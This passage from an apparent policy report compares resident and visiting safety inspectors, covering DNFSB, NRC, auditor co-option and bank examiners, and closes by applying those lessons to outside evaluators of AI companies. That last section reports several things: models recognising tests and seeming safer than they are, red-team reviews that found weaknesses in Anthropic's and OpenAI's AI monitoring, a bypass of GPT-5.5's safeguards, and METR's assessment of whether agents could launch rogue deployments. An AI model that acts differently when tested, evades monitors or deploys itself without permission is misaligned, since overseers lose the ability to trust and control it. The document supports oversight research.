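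In May 2026, workers in training found a glovebox (a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves) that held containers with a total volume of 6.62 litres, just above the limit of 6.6. One container held 2.84 litres, above its own limit of 2.2. The contractor put the infraction in its lowest risk category, but it had lasted about two months. By the formula used earlier, an annual two-week audit that notices 80 per cent of the infractions it overlaps with would have had a 16 per cent chance of catching it. That estimate is generous, because previous inspections of the glovebox had failed to count two of the containers.

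Formal recommendations take even longer. In February 2019 DNFSB issued *Recommendation 2019-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2019), on hazards at Pantex that it thought the plant did not adequately control. DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending April 17, 2026* (2026) records that in April 2026 the field office approved a package of changes to the plant's safety controls, which fulfilled commitments the Department of Energy had made in response. Approval came seven years after the recommendation, and the changes then had to be put into practice.

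The Secretary can also reject a recommendation. The department rejected a second one from 2019, about workers at Savannah River who could receive a large dose of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, after an earthquake or fire. In 2023 the Board asked instead for a yearly report on safety improvements there. The report due in April 2026 had not arrived by July.

### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, 2014

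The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant is a salt mine in New Mexico where the Department of Energy buries plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons sites. On 5 February 2014 a truck caught fire underground. Nine days later a waste drum burst and released small amounts of plutonium and americium into the open air. About 20 workers received small internal radiation doses, and the plant buried no more waste until 2017.

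The Board does not appear to have had a resident inspector at the plant. A 2009 archived copy of the Board's list of *Weekly Site Reps Reports* names seven other sites but not the plant, which is also not among the five sites with residents today. This seems to be a good case for posting one. The department's investigators found that the truck was poorly maintained and that its automatic fire suppression system was out of use. An inspector who went underground every week could have noticed either problem.

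The mistake that led to the burst drum happened at Los Alamos, which did have resident inspectors. Workers there had used a wheat-based cat litter as an absorbent for nitrate salts, which can react violently with organic material. A revised procedure had called for an organic absorbent where the site needed an inorganic one, and crews filled hundreds of drums under it before one burst.

A resident inspector could have watched the packing repeatedly and seen workers following the written procedure correctly. Recognising the danger required a chemist, or someone who checked the procedure against the chemistry. Periodic audits of the waste programme also missed the danger. A second set of resident inspectors at the mine would have seen a sealed drum with acceptable paperwork.

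The department responded by adding more specialist visits. It created technical reviews in which a team that includes people from the mine visits the sites that send waste and examines how they prepare it. A Board engineer travelled to Los Alamos to observe one of these reviews over a weekend in May 2026, as DNFSB's Los Alamos report for 8 May describes. Residents still watch the work between these visits. In June, one of them observed workers cutting up a contaminated glovebox in the building where the drum had been packed, according to DNFSB's report for 12 June.

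### More residents or more specialists

In August 2018 the Board's acting chairman, Bruce Hamilton, announced a plan that would have raised the number of resident inspectors from 10 to 18 and cut the total staff by about a third, to 79. All of the cuts would have been at headquarters.

Hamilton argued that inspectors are most useful close to the hazards, and that the agency had too many people in Washington relative to the field. Two residents cannot see much of a site the size of Los Alamos. A third or fourth could cover some nights and weekends, and would make it easier to keep someone on site when colleagues travel.

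Opponents, including New Mexico's senators, thought the plan would weaken the Board just as the department was restricting its access. Headquarters employs the specialists in explosives, earthquakes, criticality and fire who develop a resident's concern into a case the department has to answer. Without them, residents might have settled fewer questions even while raising more. Congress blocked the plan and, in a December 2019 law, set a minimum of 110 staff for the Board.

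The Nevada site offers some support for the opponents. The NNSA runs experiments there, about 1,000 feet underground, that use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. People had known since at least 1989 that geological faults ran through the tunnels. Board specialists inspected the tunnels and found signs that rock had moved 17 feet or more in past events, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab*. They also found that the earthquake safety controls did not explicitly account for movement along these faults.

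A resident engineer could have walked past the faults every day without knowing whether they mattered. Visits should be best at catching defects like these, which persist and take specialist knowledge to assess. But the faults were not fixed after they were found. The department said in December 2024 that it was planning a study, and the Board's staff later said that nothing substantive had happened.

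### Disputes over access

The restrictions that worried opponents in 2018 came from the department's Order 140.1, issued that May. Defense Daily reported that the order sharply limited the Board's access to contractors. The order also allowed the department to withhold documents it considered part of its internal deliberations. At a public hearing in August, Board staff testified that they had had trouble getting information since the order, including about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems at the plutonium facility there. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that officials denied they were changing their approach to safety and refused to suspend the order.

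Congress sided with the Board. A December 2019 law strengthened its right of access, and the Board must now tell Congress twice a year which of its written requests the department has denied. In 2021 Congress directed the two agencies to write down how they would work together. They signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplementary agreement that May.

The arrangement held for a while. In January 2026, the Board's only remaining member reported to Congress that the department had not formally denied the Board anything in the previous six months (Lee, 2026). But the department had been slow, which can have the same effect as refusing. The Board's staff had spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at the underground laboratory in Nevada. Meanwhile, NNSA leaders conditionally approved an exemption from fire safety requirements, even though the agency's experts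 had found the exemption technically unjustified.

Lee's next report, in July, was much harsher. She called the difficulties the most significant in the Board's history and listed eight explicit denials between January and June, along with many requests the department had not answered (Lee (2026)). Some of the refusals followed a 10 March memorandum from the department's senior leaders, titled "Clarifying Instructions Regarding Interface with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board".

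Most of the denials of access concerned meetings, schedules and internal reports. The NNSA stopped letting the Board's staff listen to a regular call in which its sites discuss safety problems. It ended their access to weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, to planning sessions they had attended for ten years, and to the schedule of underground experiments in Nevada. It also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex.

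The NNSA also halted a safety review without formally denying the Board's request. The Board's specialists were examining electrical testers that workers connect to nuclear explosives at Pantex, where stray current could be dangerous. They met twice with the people responsible, in January and February. On 11 March, a day after the memorandum, the NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction over the subject. It had not given an answer by July.

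The NNSA justified the formal denials by saying that some of the material was deliberative, concerned facilities outside the Board's remit, or was for internal use only. These reasons have some merit, since officials may speak less freely with an overseer in the room, and the Board's authority does not extend to every building on a site. But the law lets the Board judge what it needs, and the department was in effect making that judgement itself.

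None of these eight denials kept a resident out of a building. They still matter to residents, because an inspector who does not know when hazardous work will happen can observe it only by chance. The loss is worse for a remote overseer, whose access can be cut off by changing a password or a mailing list, whereas a resident has to be refused entry in person. DNFSB's *NNSS Report for January 2026* (2026) records that the Board's staff did no work on site in Nevada that month, so its knowledge of the site depended heavily on reports and databases. In February the NNSA cut off access to the databases without telling the Board. The staff visited in April and met the field office's lawyer about the denials, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). The dispute was still unresolved in late November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported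 on it in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

### The weekly reports stop

In the summer of 2026 the Board also stopped publishing its residents' weekly reports. The latest known report covers the week ending 12 June, and Exchange Monitor reported the suspension on 23 July. The Board said in a notice that it was not posting such documents while it worked with the department on "the document sensitivity review process". As of late November, there was no sign that publication had resumed.

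This security review has a precedent. After the attacks of September 2001, the Board had the department recheck its public documents, including weekly reports, for information that could help an enemy. DNFSB (2001) explained that the Secretary of Energy is legally responsible for such decisions. Weapons sites have secrets, and a security review may be sincere. But it also lets the inspected organisation delay what its inspectors publish, and this review came during the worst access dispute in the Board's history.

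The suspension hurts the Board more than a similar one would hurt the NRC, which could still fine a company in private. Resident inspectors can still report to their managers and question contractors. But journalists, people living nearby and members of Congress can no longer follow small problems from week to week, and much of the Board's influence comes from their attention.

The Board also cannot issue formal recommendations, its other main tool, because it lacks a quorum, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an advocacy text. It has lacked one since January 2025 because it needs three members and Patricia Lee is the only one left, according to an August Seattle Times article reproduced in part in Savannah River Site Watch's *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026). As of July, President Trump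 had announced no nominees in his second term, although the White House had requested $45 million for the agency, $3 million more than the year before.

Lee can still send letters, but the department often doesn't answer them. In October 2025 the Board sent the department the results of an investigation that began with workers' allegations about the quality of safety components for nuclear weapons at Pantex. The Board identified 19 possible improvements and asked for a response by 15 April 2026, but had received none by July.

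## Evidence on whether inspectors are co-opted

An inspector can also stop reporting problems when nobody has blocked access or stopped a report. Overseers are co-opted, or captured, when they come to share or serve the interests or outlook of the people they oversee. Tirole's model shows how this could happen even among rational people, but not how often it does.

Inspectors can be co-opted in at least four ways. The company may pay them, either openly as a client or secretly with a bribe. They may hope to work for the company one day. They may make friends among the staff, or rely on staff for information, and not want to spoil the relationship. Finally, they may come to see things as the company does without gaining anything from it.

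Living near a plant and working there every day should make friendship and a shared outlook with staff more likely, since both grow with time spent together. It doesn't change who pays the inspector, and it probably has only a small effect on hopes of a job. Residents may depend on staff for information either more or less than visiting inspectors do. They need the staff's goodwill every day, but Greher and colleagues noted that they could inspect a plant without an escort and find documents without help. A visitor who has only a week relies on staff to explain much more.

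### Paying the auditor

The best experiment on co-option studied periodic outside auditors rather than resident inspectors. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced a system in which the more polluting factories had to hire an outside firm each year to audit their emissions. The auditors visited three times a year, for about a day each time, and sent their report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms*, tested what happened when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

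J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* describes an experiment with 473 factories, mostly textile plants, in two heavily polluted regions. Researchers randomly chose 233 factories for a reformed audit system that ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the old one. Under the reform, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Experts from other auditing bodies, usually engineering colleges, repeated the measurements after a random fifth of the visits, typically within about six days. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more.

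The repeat measurements show how inaccurate the auditors' reports were. The table gives the share of soot and dust readings that fell just inside the legal limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

| System | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central payment | 39% | 14% |

In the old system, the share of readings that auditors reported as just under the limit was 54 percentage points higher than the true share. The reform cut this excess to 25 points. Factories in the reformed system also emitted less pollution when the researchers surveyed them about six months after the last audit.

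These auditors had little time to form relationships at the factories, and the old system already barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors also had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could decertify them for inaccurate reports. These rules did not keep them honest. Rotation does little to prevent co-option when the inspected sites pay the auditors, because an auditor who leaves one site needs business from the next.

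Prices suggest some auditors never took the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many of the most reputable auditors told the researchers they had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not do accurate work at a profit.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell which mattered most. In its first year the central fund paid 45,000 rupees for each audit, nearly twice the usual price. Some of the improvement may have come from a fee that covered the cost of the work. The repeat measurements could also have had a large effect on their own, since auditors knew someone might check their readings.

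The NRC has always assigned and paid its own inspectors, as two parts of the Gujarat reform require. It has been weaker on the third part, independent repeat checks. Its Performance Appraisal Teams were supposed to check inspectors' objectivity, but GAO found in 1979 that in about two years the teams had evaluated the management of only five reactor sites, none of which had a resident inspector.

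A second experiment in Gujarat tested more frequent government inspections. Retired staff of the regulator made extra visits to a random half of the factories, raising inspections there from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. But pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. Duflo and colleagues, whose analysis of this part was still preliminary, thought too many steps separated an inspection from a penalty. More frequent visits by honest inspectors may change little if a company can ignore what they find.

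### When the same inspector comes back

Familiarity is harder to study than payment because nobody has randomly assigned inspectors to stay or leave. The closest substitute is to compare inspectors who return to a site with those new to it.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied records of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands. The audits covered matters such as working hours, pay and child labour. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. They also reported fewer when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit, and when the audit team had less training or experience.

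Repairs made after earlier audits would lower the violation count for a new auditor as well as a returning one, so they would not explain why returning auditors report fewer violations. A more serious problem is that reported violations, like the NRC's findings, depend on the auditor as well as the site. A returning auditor may report fewer because they know which apparent faults are harmless. Ruling this out requires a measure of quality that the inspector does not control.

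In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah linked US Food and Drug Administration inspections of medical device plants to later recalls of the plants' products. Recalls became more likely as the same investigator returned to a plant. This suggests that returning investigators were missing serious faults, since merely learning to ignore trivial ones should not have increased recalls. However, the same pattern would appear if the agency sent investigators back to plants that were in trouble, as it might.

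Neither study can show why returning inspectors find less. They may have grown to like the people they inspect, or they may look at the same things as last time and assume that the rest is still in order. The senior resident at Davis-Besse made the second mistake when he relied on his good opinion of the company's corrosion programme. If habit is the cause, an agency could keep the inspector and change the inspection route or checklist, which is much cheaper than relocating an inspector and their family.

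All of these inspectors visited sites for days at a time, months apart. A resident spends as much time with the staff in a few weeks as these inspectors did over several visits. If the effect depends on hours together, it would appear in residents almost immediately, and a limit of several years on a posting would come far too late. But residents also see the plant on many more days, so a resident who has become a little less alert may still notice more than a fresh visitor. We can't tell from these studies which effect is larger.

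### Hopes of a job

An inspector who wants to work for a company has a reason to please it. But companies also hire former regulators for their expertise, so an ambitious inspector may prefer to look formidable. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private firms when enforcement was intense. This fits the idea that firms hire regulators for their expertise better than the idea that regulators go easy on future employers.

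Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. These examiners don't work on the premises of the firms that apply, so the hope of a job can influence overseers who aren't embedded.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, tested several explanations for leniency. State and federal examiners take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so any lasting difference in their ratings of the same banks must come from the examiners. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the states' concern for their local economies and partly to their more limited resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs. Regulators can apparently be lenient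 with a company because they care about the place that depends on it, which is more like sharing the company's outlook than trading favors with it.

The NRC doesn't post residents to a site whose owner recently employed them, but the bigger temptation may come at the end of a posting. Many reactors are in thinly populated areas where the plant may be a major employer. A resident who must move on but whose family wants to stay will find the plant an obvious place to apply. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) warned that many experienced residents might resign instead of moving. A rotation rule that weakens friendships with plant staff could therefore strengthen residents' hopes of a job at the plant. There seem to be no figures on how many former residents have joined the plants they inspected.

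A waiting period deals with this directly. A 2004 law bars senior federal bank examiners from taking a job with a bank they examined until a year after they leave the agency, and the Federal Reserve extended the restriction to more of its examiners in 2016. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests such cooling-off periods for evaluators inside AI companies to protect the companies' secrets. These could also protect the evaluators' independence if the periods covered jobs with the company they had evaluated as well as with its rivals.

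### Examiners inside the New York banks

The most detailed insiders' accounts of co-option among resident overseers come from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why the New York Fed's supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim and his colleagues interviewed about two dozen people there. His 2009 report, which the official inquiry into the crisis later made public, described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and so pursued problems less forcefully. One employee said they saw the capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

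The three-week figure comes from a single remark, and people looking back on a disaster may exaggerate how obvious the warning signs were. If three weeks were typical, no practical rotation limit would be short enough, but the report is better evidence that staff recognised the problem than of how fast it develops.

Beim also found that New York Fed staff were reluctant to contradict their superiors, and that criticism of a bank tended to weaken as it passed through layers of review. From outside, it is hard to tell whether an examiner is keeping quiet to please a manager or to please a bank. Rotation would not help examiners who keep quiet to please a manager, because they would still have the same manager.

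In 2011 the New York Fed hired a group of new examiners to work inside the largest banks. One of them, a lawyer named Carmen Segarra, was assigned to examine legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and she said they pressed her to change her finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months, and denied that her finding was the reason. She sued and lost. The courts did not decide who was right about Goldman, because the supervisory guidance she relied on was not a law or regulation.

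Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversation, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts. In one recording, the examiners discuss a deal between Goldman and a Spanish bank that the team's senior official thought legal but shady. They raised it with Goldman rather gently, and afterwards one of them worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future.

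Bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, but that right is most useful to those who already know what to ask for. Examiners who rely on the bank to volunteer other information risk losing it if they are unpleasant. NRC resident inspectors depend less on the plant for information because they can see for themselves whether a valve is shut.

The recordings are stronger evidence than recollections, but they cover only one team, and the public heard only a selection. Segarra worked at the same bank for the same months as that team without becoming deferential. Like the newcomers in the studies of repeat visits, she was new and came from outside, and she found that noticing a problem was not enough to persuade her superiors.

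Supervisors have since reduced the power of on-site examiners. By 2015 a committee run from Washington had replaced the New York Fed in directing the supervision of the largest banks. In 2013 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, invited foreign supervisors to review its work. They advised it to reconsider keeping examiners in the banks' offices, and the agency expanded its group of lead experts, who compare the same risk across several banks. These are sensible precautions against examiners becoming friendly with banks or dependent on them, but they would do less about timidity in the supervisors' own hierarchy, which can persist wherever the supervisors work.

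### What reviewers have found among NRC residents

There is little evidence that the NRC's resident inspectors have been co-opted, compared with the evidence from the banks. In 1979 GAO expected inspectors to find it hard to stay objective on site, particularly if they worked alone. It thought a resident would soon be on first-name terms with many of the staff and might come to feel part of the plant's organisation. He might even defend the plant when outsiders questioned it, because their questions would seem to reflect on his own judgement. This prediction was plausible, but GAO had not seen it happen.

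Reviewers found that residents were citing plants for fewer violations than NRC officials had expected. One resident had reported 14 in a year and another had reported two. One official speculated that residents were losing their objectivity. Another thought they might be passing the violations they found to regional inspectors to report. The head of the inspection office was unsure whether the number was low or what a low number would mean, and GAO agreed with him. Plants with residents might also have broken fewer rules because a resident was watching.

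Greher and colleagues reported in 1980 that supervisors who spoke to their resident inspectors almost every day had found no clear evidence of lost objectivity. The supervisors listened for hints, such as a resident saying "my licensee". That is a weak test, because an inspector who has learned to avoid the phrase may still have lost objectivity. A few people in the regional offices and at headquarters were less convinced than the supervisors.

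The plants' owners were enthusiastic about residents but unwilling to say that residents made the plants safer. They thought a resident could explain a plant's technical problems to the NRC more effectively than their own employees could. An owner would want that both from a fair-minded inspector who understood the plant and from one who had started to argue the owner's case.

By 1983 the NRC had concluded that its resident inspectors had generally not lost their objectivity, but GAO noted that the agency still had only limited means to measure this. The conclusion is therefore weak evidence, because the NRC would probably have reached it even if inspectors had lost their objectivity.

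In the most relevant recent case, an inspector completed a posting as a resident at one nuclear facility and later became a resident at a neighbouring facility run by the same company. A complaint alleged that the inspector had also spent several years in between as an NRC engineer on matters involving the company, and so could not meet the agency's standards for objectivity. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) did not substantiate the claim that the posting broke NRC policy, because managers had considered the factors listed in the rules. It did find that one assignment in between had involved dealings with the company that might have looked like work on its affairs, and that the NRC's rules on repeat postings were inconsistent. The office was investigating whether managers had followed the rules for the posting, not whether the inspector had become lenient.

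Another investigation came closer to checking an inspector's work. An outsider doubted a public inspection report, partly because it described an evaluation of an emergency diesel generator but listed no documents about the generator. The inspector general confirmed that the inspectors had done the review at the place and on the date stated. The investigators then sampled reports from all four regions and found that inspectors differed widely in how much supporting detail they gave. This matters for co-option because a second inspector needs a reliable record to know where the first one looked.

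The clearest recent example of industry influence at the NRC involved senior managers, not resident inspectors. The agency was testing electrical faults that can cause explosions and fires in switchgear. In August 2019, people from the nuclear industry met privately with NRC managers and asked them to stop the tests. A manager halted the tests the same day, which made about $437,000 worth of experiments unusable. The manager agreed with the industry that the test procedures were inadequate, but the NRC later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, at an additional cost of about $377,000. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that undocumented contacts with the industry had influenced the decision to halt the tests.

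Industry representatives often ask for such private meetings, which the NRC calls drop-ins. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Drop-In Meeting Policies and Procedures* (2022) found that the agency had little guidance on them and relied too much on individual staff to behave appropriately. Limits on residents' friendships would not restrict these meetings. Drop-ins also give industry access to senior managers, who can stop a research programme that concerns every plant, whereas a resident can overlook a fault at one.

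None of these reviews documents a company using money or friendship to keep an NRC resident inspector quiet, but few of the reviewers were looking for this. Other causes adequately explain the failures at Davis-Besse and Peach Bottom, such as inspectors' lack of expertise and their absence from night shifts. There is therefore little evidence either way on whether residents are co-opted.

The NRC could learn more about co-option from its own rotations of resident inspectors. When a new resident finds a fault that was present before he or she arrived, the predecessor missed it. If new residents regularly found many such faults in their first year, and found more when their predecessors had served longer postings, familiarity would be the likely cause. New residents are still learning the plant, so they would miss some old faults and the test would understate the problem.

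### Rules on friends and money

The NRC tries to prevent friendships between resident inspectors and plant employees. Early residents could not attend company-sponsored social or recreational events, carpool with company employees or, at some sites, ride the company bus. The rules also affected their families. GAO described an inspector who had to think about which clubs his wife joined and whom his children chose as best friends, in towns where plant employees might be the only people with similar backgrounds. By 2022 the NRC used milder wording, which discouraged residents from social activities that involved plant employees. It also required them to tell their managers about any earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors.

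There seems to be no study of whether these limits work, and they could backfire, because a resident with no friends in town spends most waking hours with the plant's staff. Greher and colleagues thought that isolation from the agency could itself reduce objectivity. The limits also make recruitment harder, as GAO recognised, although it still considered a strict code necessary.

Financial rules are easier to enforce because share ownership is recorded. The NRC forbids certain employees to own securities in companies on a list it publishes each year. In 2025 the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that 11 employees had admitted to holding such securities within the past year. The investigations completed so far found no sign that the employees had done significant work on matters involving those companies or gained much from the shares. The NRC's ethics officials told the employees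 to sell. Employees who report themselves are likely to have been careless, so these cases are weak evidence about employees who conceal their holdings.

### A colleague and a supervisor

The NRC's main remedy for isolation is a second resident. Greher and colleagues reported that other agencies with resident inspectors consistently recommended giving an inspector a colleague on site. A colleague gives the inspector companionship from outside the plant's staff and makes a private arrangement with the company harder to hide.

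A second resident is a weaker safeguard against a shared outlook. It was acknowledged that the junior resident would not be a true equal, particularly since many juniors came from utilities or the Navy without NRC experience. Someone who learns the job from the senior resident may also learn to ignore the same problems. Davis-Besse had two residents for most of the time its reactor head was corroding. The difference between state and federal bank examiners suggests that a check by another organisation is more effective than one by a colleague in the same office.

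Supervisors are supposed to provide a more distant view. In the first years they telephoned residents almost every workday but found it hard to visit, because the new programme had increased their workload. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, a chapter of its inspection manual, now calls for managers to be involved in inspectors' work on site. According to the chapter, feedback from the industry and internal reviews showed the need for this.

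The manual defines objectivity as impartiality both towards and against a company, which is fair, since a hostile inspector can be as wrong as a friendly one. But supervisors are more likely to hear that an inspector is too harsh than too lenient, because the company can complain about harshness and nobody at the plant has a reason to complain about leniency. Supervisors who respond mainly to complaints will therefore tend to make inspectors more lenient. They can correct for this by visiting without waiting for a complaint, and by asking plant workers as well as plant managers what the resident inspector has been doing.

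### How long residents may stay

The NRC has also limited how long a resident can remain at a site, and it has relaxed the limit several times.

| Year | Limit on a posting |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Three to five years |
| 1983 | Five years, with extensions possible |
| 1997 | Five years, with a trial of seven planned |
| 2022 | Seven years |
| 2024 | Seven years, but managers may approve repeat postings |
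| 2025 | Commissioners approve ten years |

Moving cost residents money almost from the start. By 1980 they were losing an average of $5,000 each on a move because the government did not cover all their expenses, and one had lost $14,000. Some hesitated to accept a promotion that would mean moving again so soon. The NRC asked Congress for permission to pay more, and in the meantime let its regional heads recommend extensions beyond five years.

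Compulsory relocation also reduced inspectors' expertise. GAO reported in 1983 that a resident needed one to two years to get to know a plant fully. A resident would therefore be less than fully proficient for 20 to 40 per cent of a five-year posting, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of a ten-year posting. GAO agreed that moving inspectors helped their objectivity by giving them more varied experience, but thought there was a better way to protect it.

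NRC staff took a more favourable view of the rule in 1997, writing that the five-year policy "appears to have contributed to maintaining objectivity" (NRC (1997)), even as they planned the trial of seven years. But the policy applied to every resident, so there was no comparison group.

The commissioners made the latest change to help recruitment. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, argued that making residents move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded the commissioners' decision of 16 September to raise the limit to ten years. The commissioners also broadened the degrees and experience that qualify an applicant, and told the staff to let residents, as standard practice, work from home for up to three years after a posting ends so that they need not move at once.

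Whether a ten-year limit is too long depends on how quickly a resident's candour fades. In the base case of the earlier rotation calculation, raising the limit from seven years to ten lowers a resident's average value by about 11 per cent. If candour fades much more slowly, as e^(−t/20), the loss is only about 2 per cent. An empty post has no value, so in the base case the longer limit is better only where posts would otherwise be vacant more than about a tenth of the time. The NRC reported that seven resident offices were less than 90 per cent staffed in 2025, an improvement on previous years. On those figures, an exception for hard-to-staff sites would have been easier to justify than a longer limit for every site.

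Repeat postings may weaken the tenure limit more than the extra three years do. Under the 2024 revision, the regulator's senior managers can give a resident another posting at the same plant without an assignment elsewhere in between. They are supposed to consider whether other qualified candidates are available and whether the plant's leadership has changed. A change in leadership is somewhat relevant because new managers have no history with the inspector, but most of the people a resident deals with at the plant are not senior managers. A site that struggles to recruit will seldom have other candidates, so when a resident there reaches the limit, the regulator's managers will decide whether to repeat the posting with the risk of a vacancy in mind.

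The commissioners asked for a later assessment of whether these changes have helped the NRC recruit and keep residents, but not of whether residents who stay longer remain objective.

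## Outside evaluators who have worked inside AI companies

No outside evaluator has stayed at an AI company long enough for anyone to study how a long posting affects objectivity. The first to examine a leading company's systems from the inside arrived in March 2026 and left after three weeks. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models from outside the companies.

### Testing a model just before release

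AI companies save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. An outside evaluator usually gets access to a late checkpoint through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model running on another computer. The evaluator gives the model questions and tasks, studies its responses and reports to the company shortly before release.

Outside evaluators have little time to test models. They often get only 10 to 14 days' notice, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the company's Astra model but got four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted.

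Like any brief audit, this kind of test is well suited to finding lasting defects. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, will still be able to do so during the week of the test. But the test is poorly suited to finding problems that come and go while the company is training the model or already using it for its own work (internal deployment). Suppose a company trains and uses a model for 120 days, and outsiders test it during the last six. A problem that starts at a random time and lasts ten days has a 13 per cent chance of overlapping with the test.

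Even an overlap does not help if the problem lies in the company's computer network or in how it monitors its models, because the API gives access only to the model. It is as if the NRC's visitors measured a plant's electrical output and never went inside.

Evaluators may also have to leave before they can check a fix. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

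Models can also recognise tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that some models reason about how to respond to a test and may appear safer or less capable than they are. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that such a model could seem harmless in a test and behave differently in use. A model may be able to tell from the questions that it is being tested, whereas nursing homes that raise staffing before an inspection have to guess the date.

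Some outside reviews don't involve the model. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. Reviewers who have only a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they cannot check whether its facts are true.

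### Three weeks inside a monitoring system

In March, the researcher David Rein went to Anthropic to attack some of the systems it uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Rein works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Anthropic gave him substantial access to these systems and made staff available to answer questions. According to METR (2026), he found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

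Nobody could have done this work through an API. But Rein was closer to a regional inspector than a resident one, since he came to examine one subject and then left. Someone at Anthropic had proposed the exercise, which covered only some of the systems. His 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. METR published more of the findings in May.

His results do not measure how good the monitoring was overall. A skilled attacker with three weeks and inside help will probably find weaknesses in almost any security system, and a more skilled one will find more, just as the number of NRC findings depends partly on who does the inspection.

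METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher. The researchers could study OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's AI monitoring system.

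OpenAI said it had fixed all the problems that affected its working safeguards. The evaluators had not verified this, so in that respect they were no better placed than the British institute was with GPT-5.5. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, and the public summary came out three months later, on 22 October. A resident inspector could have tested the repairs and then the expanded system.

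### A periodic review of four companies

METR has also tried something closer to a periodic audit. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. It examined whether the agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

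Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

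This was a clear improvement on testing before release. METR tied the review to a period instead of a product, so the review could cover models the public might never use. The review also drew on Rein's work at Anthropic, much as an NRC visiting team can draw on what a resident inspector knows.

However, METR gave up part of the main advantage of visiting several sites. It could compare the four companies for its own purposes, but it tried not to invite public comparisons. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so we can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. A company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to leave. METR could publish the overall report without the companies' approval, but each company could redact its own non-public information.

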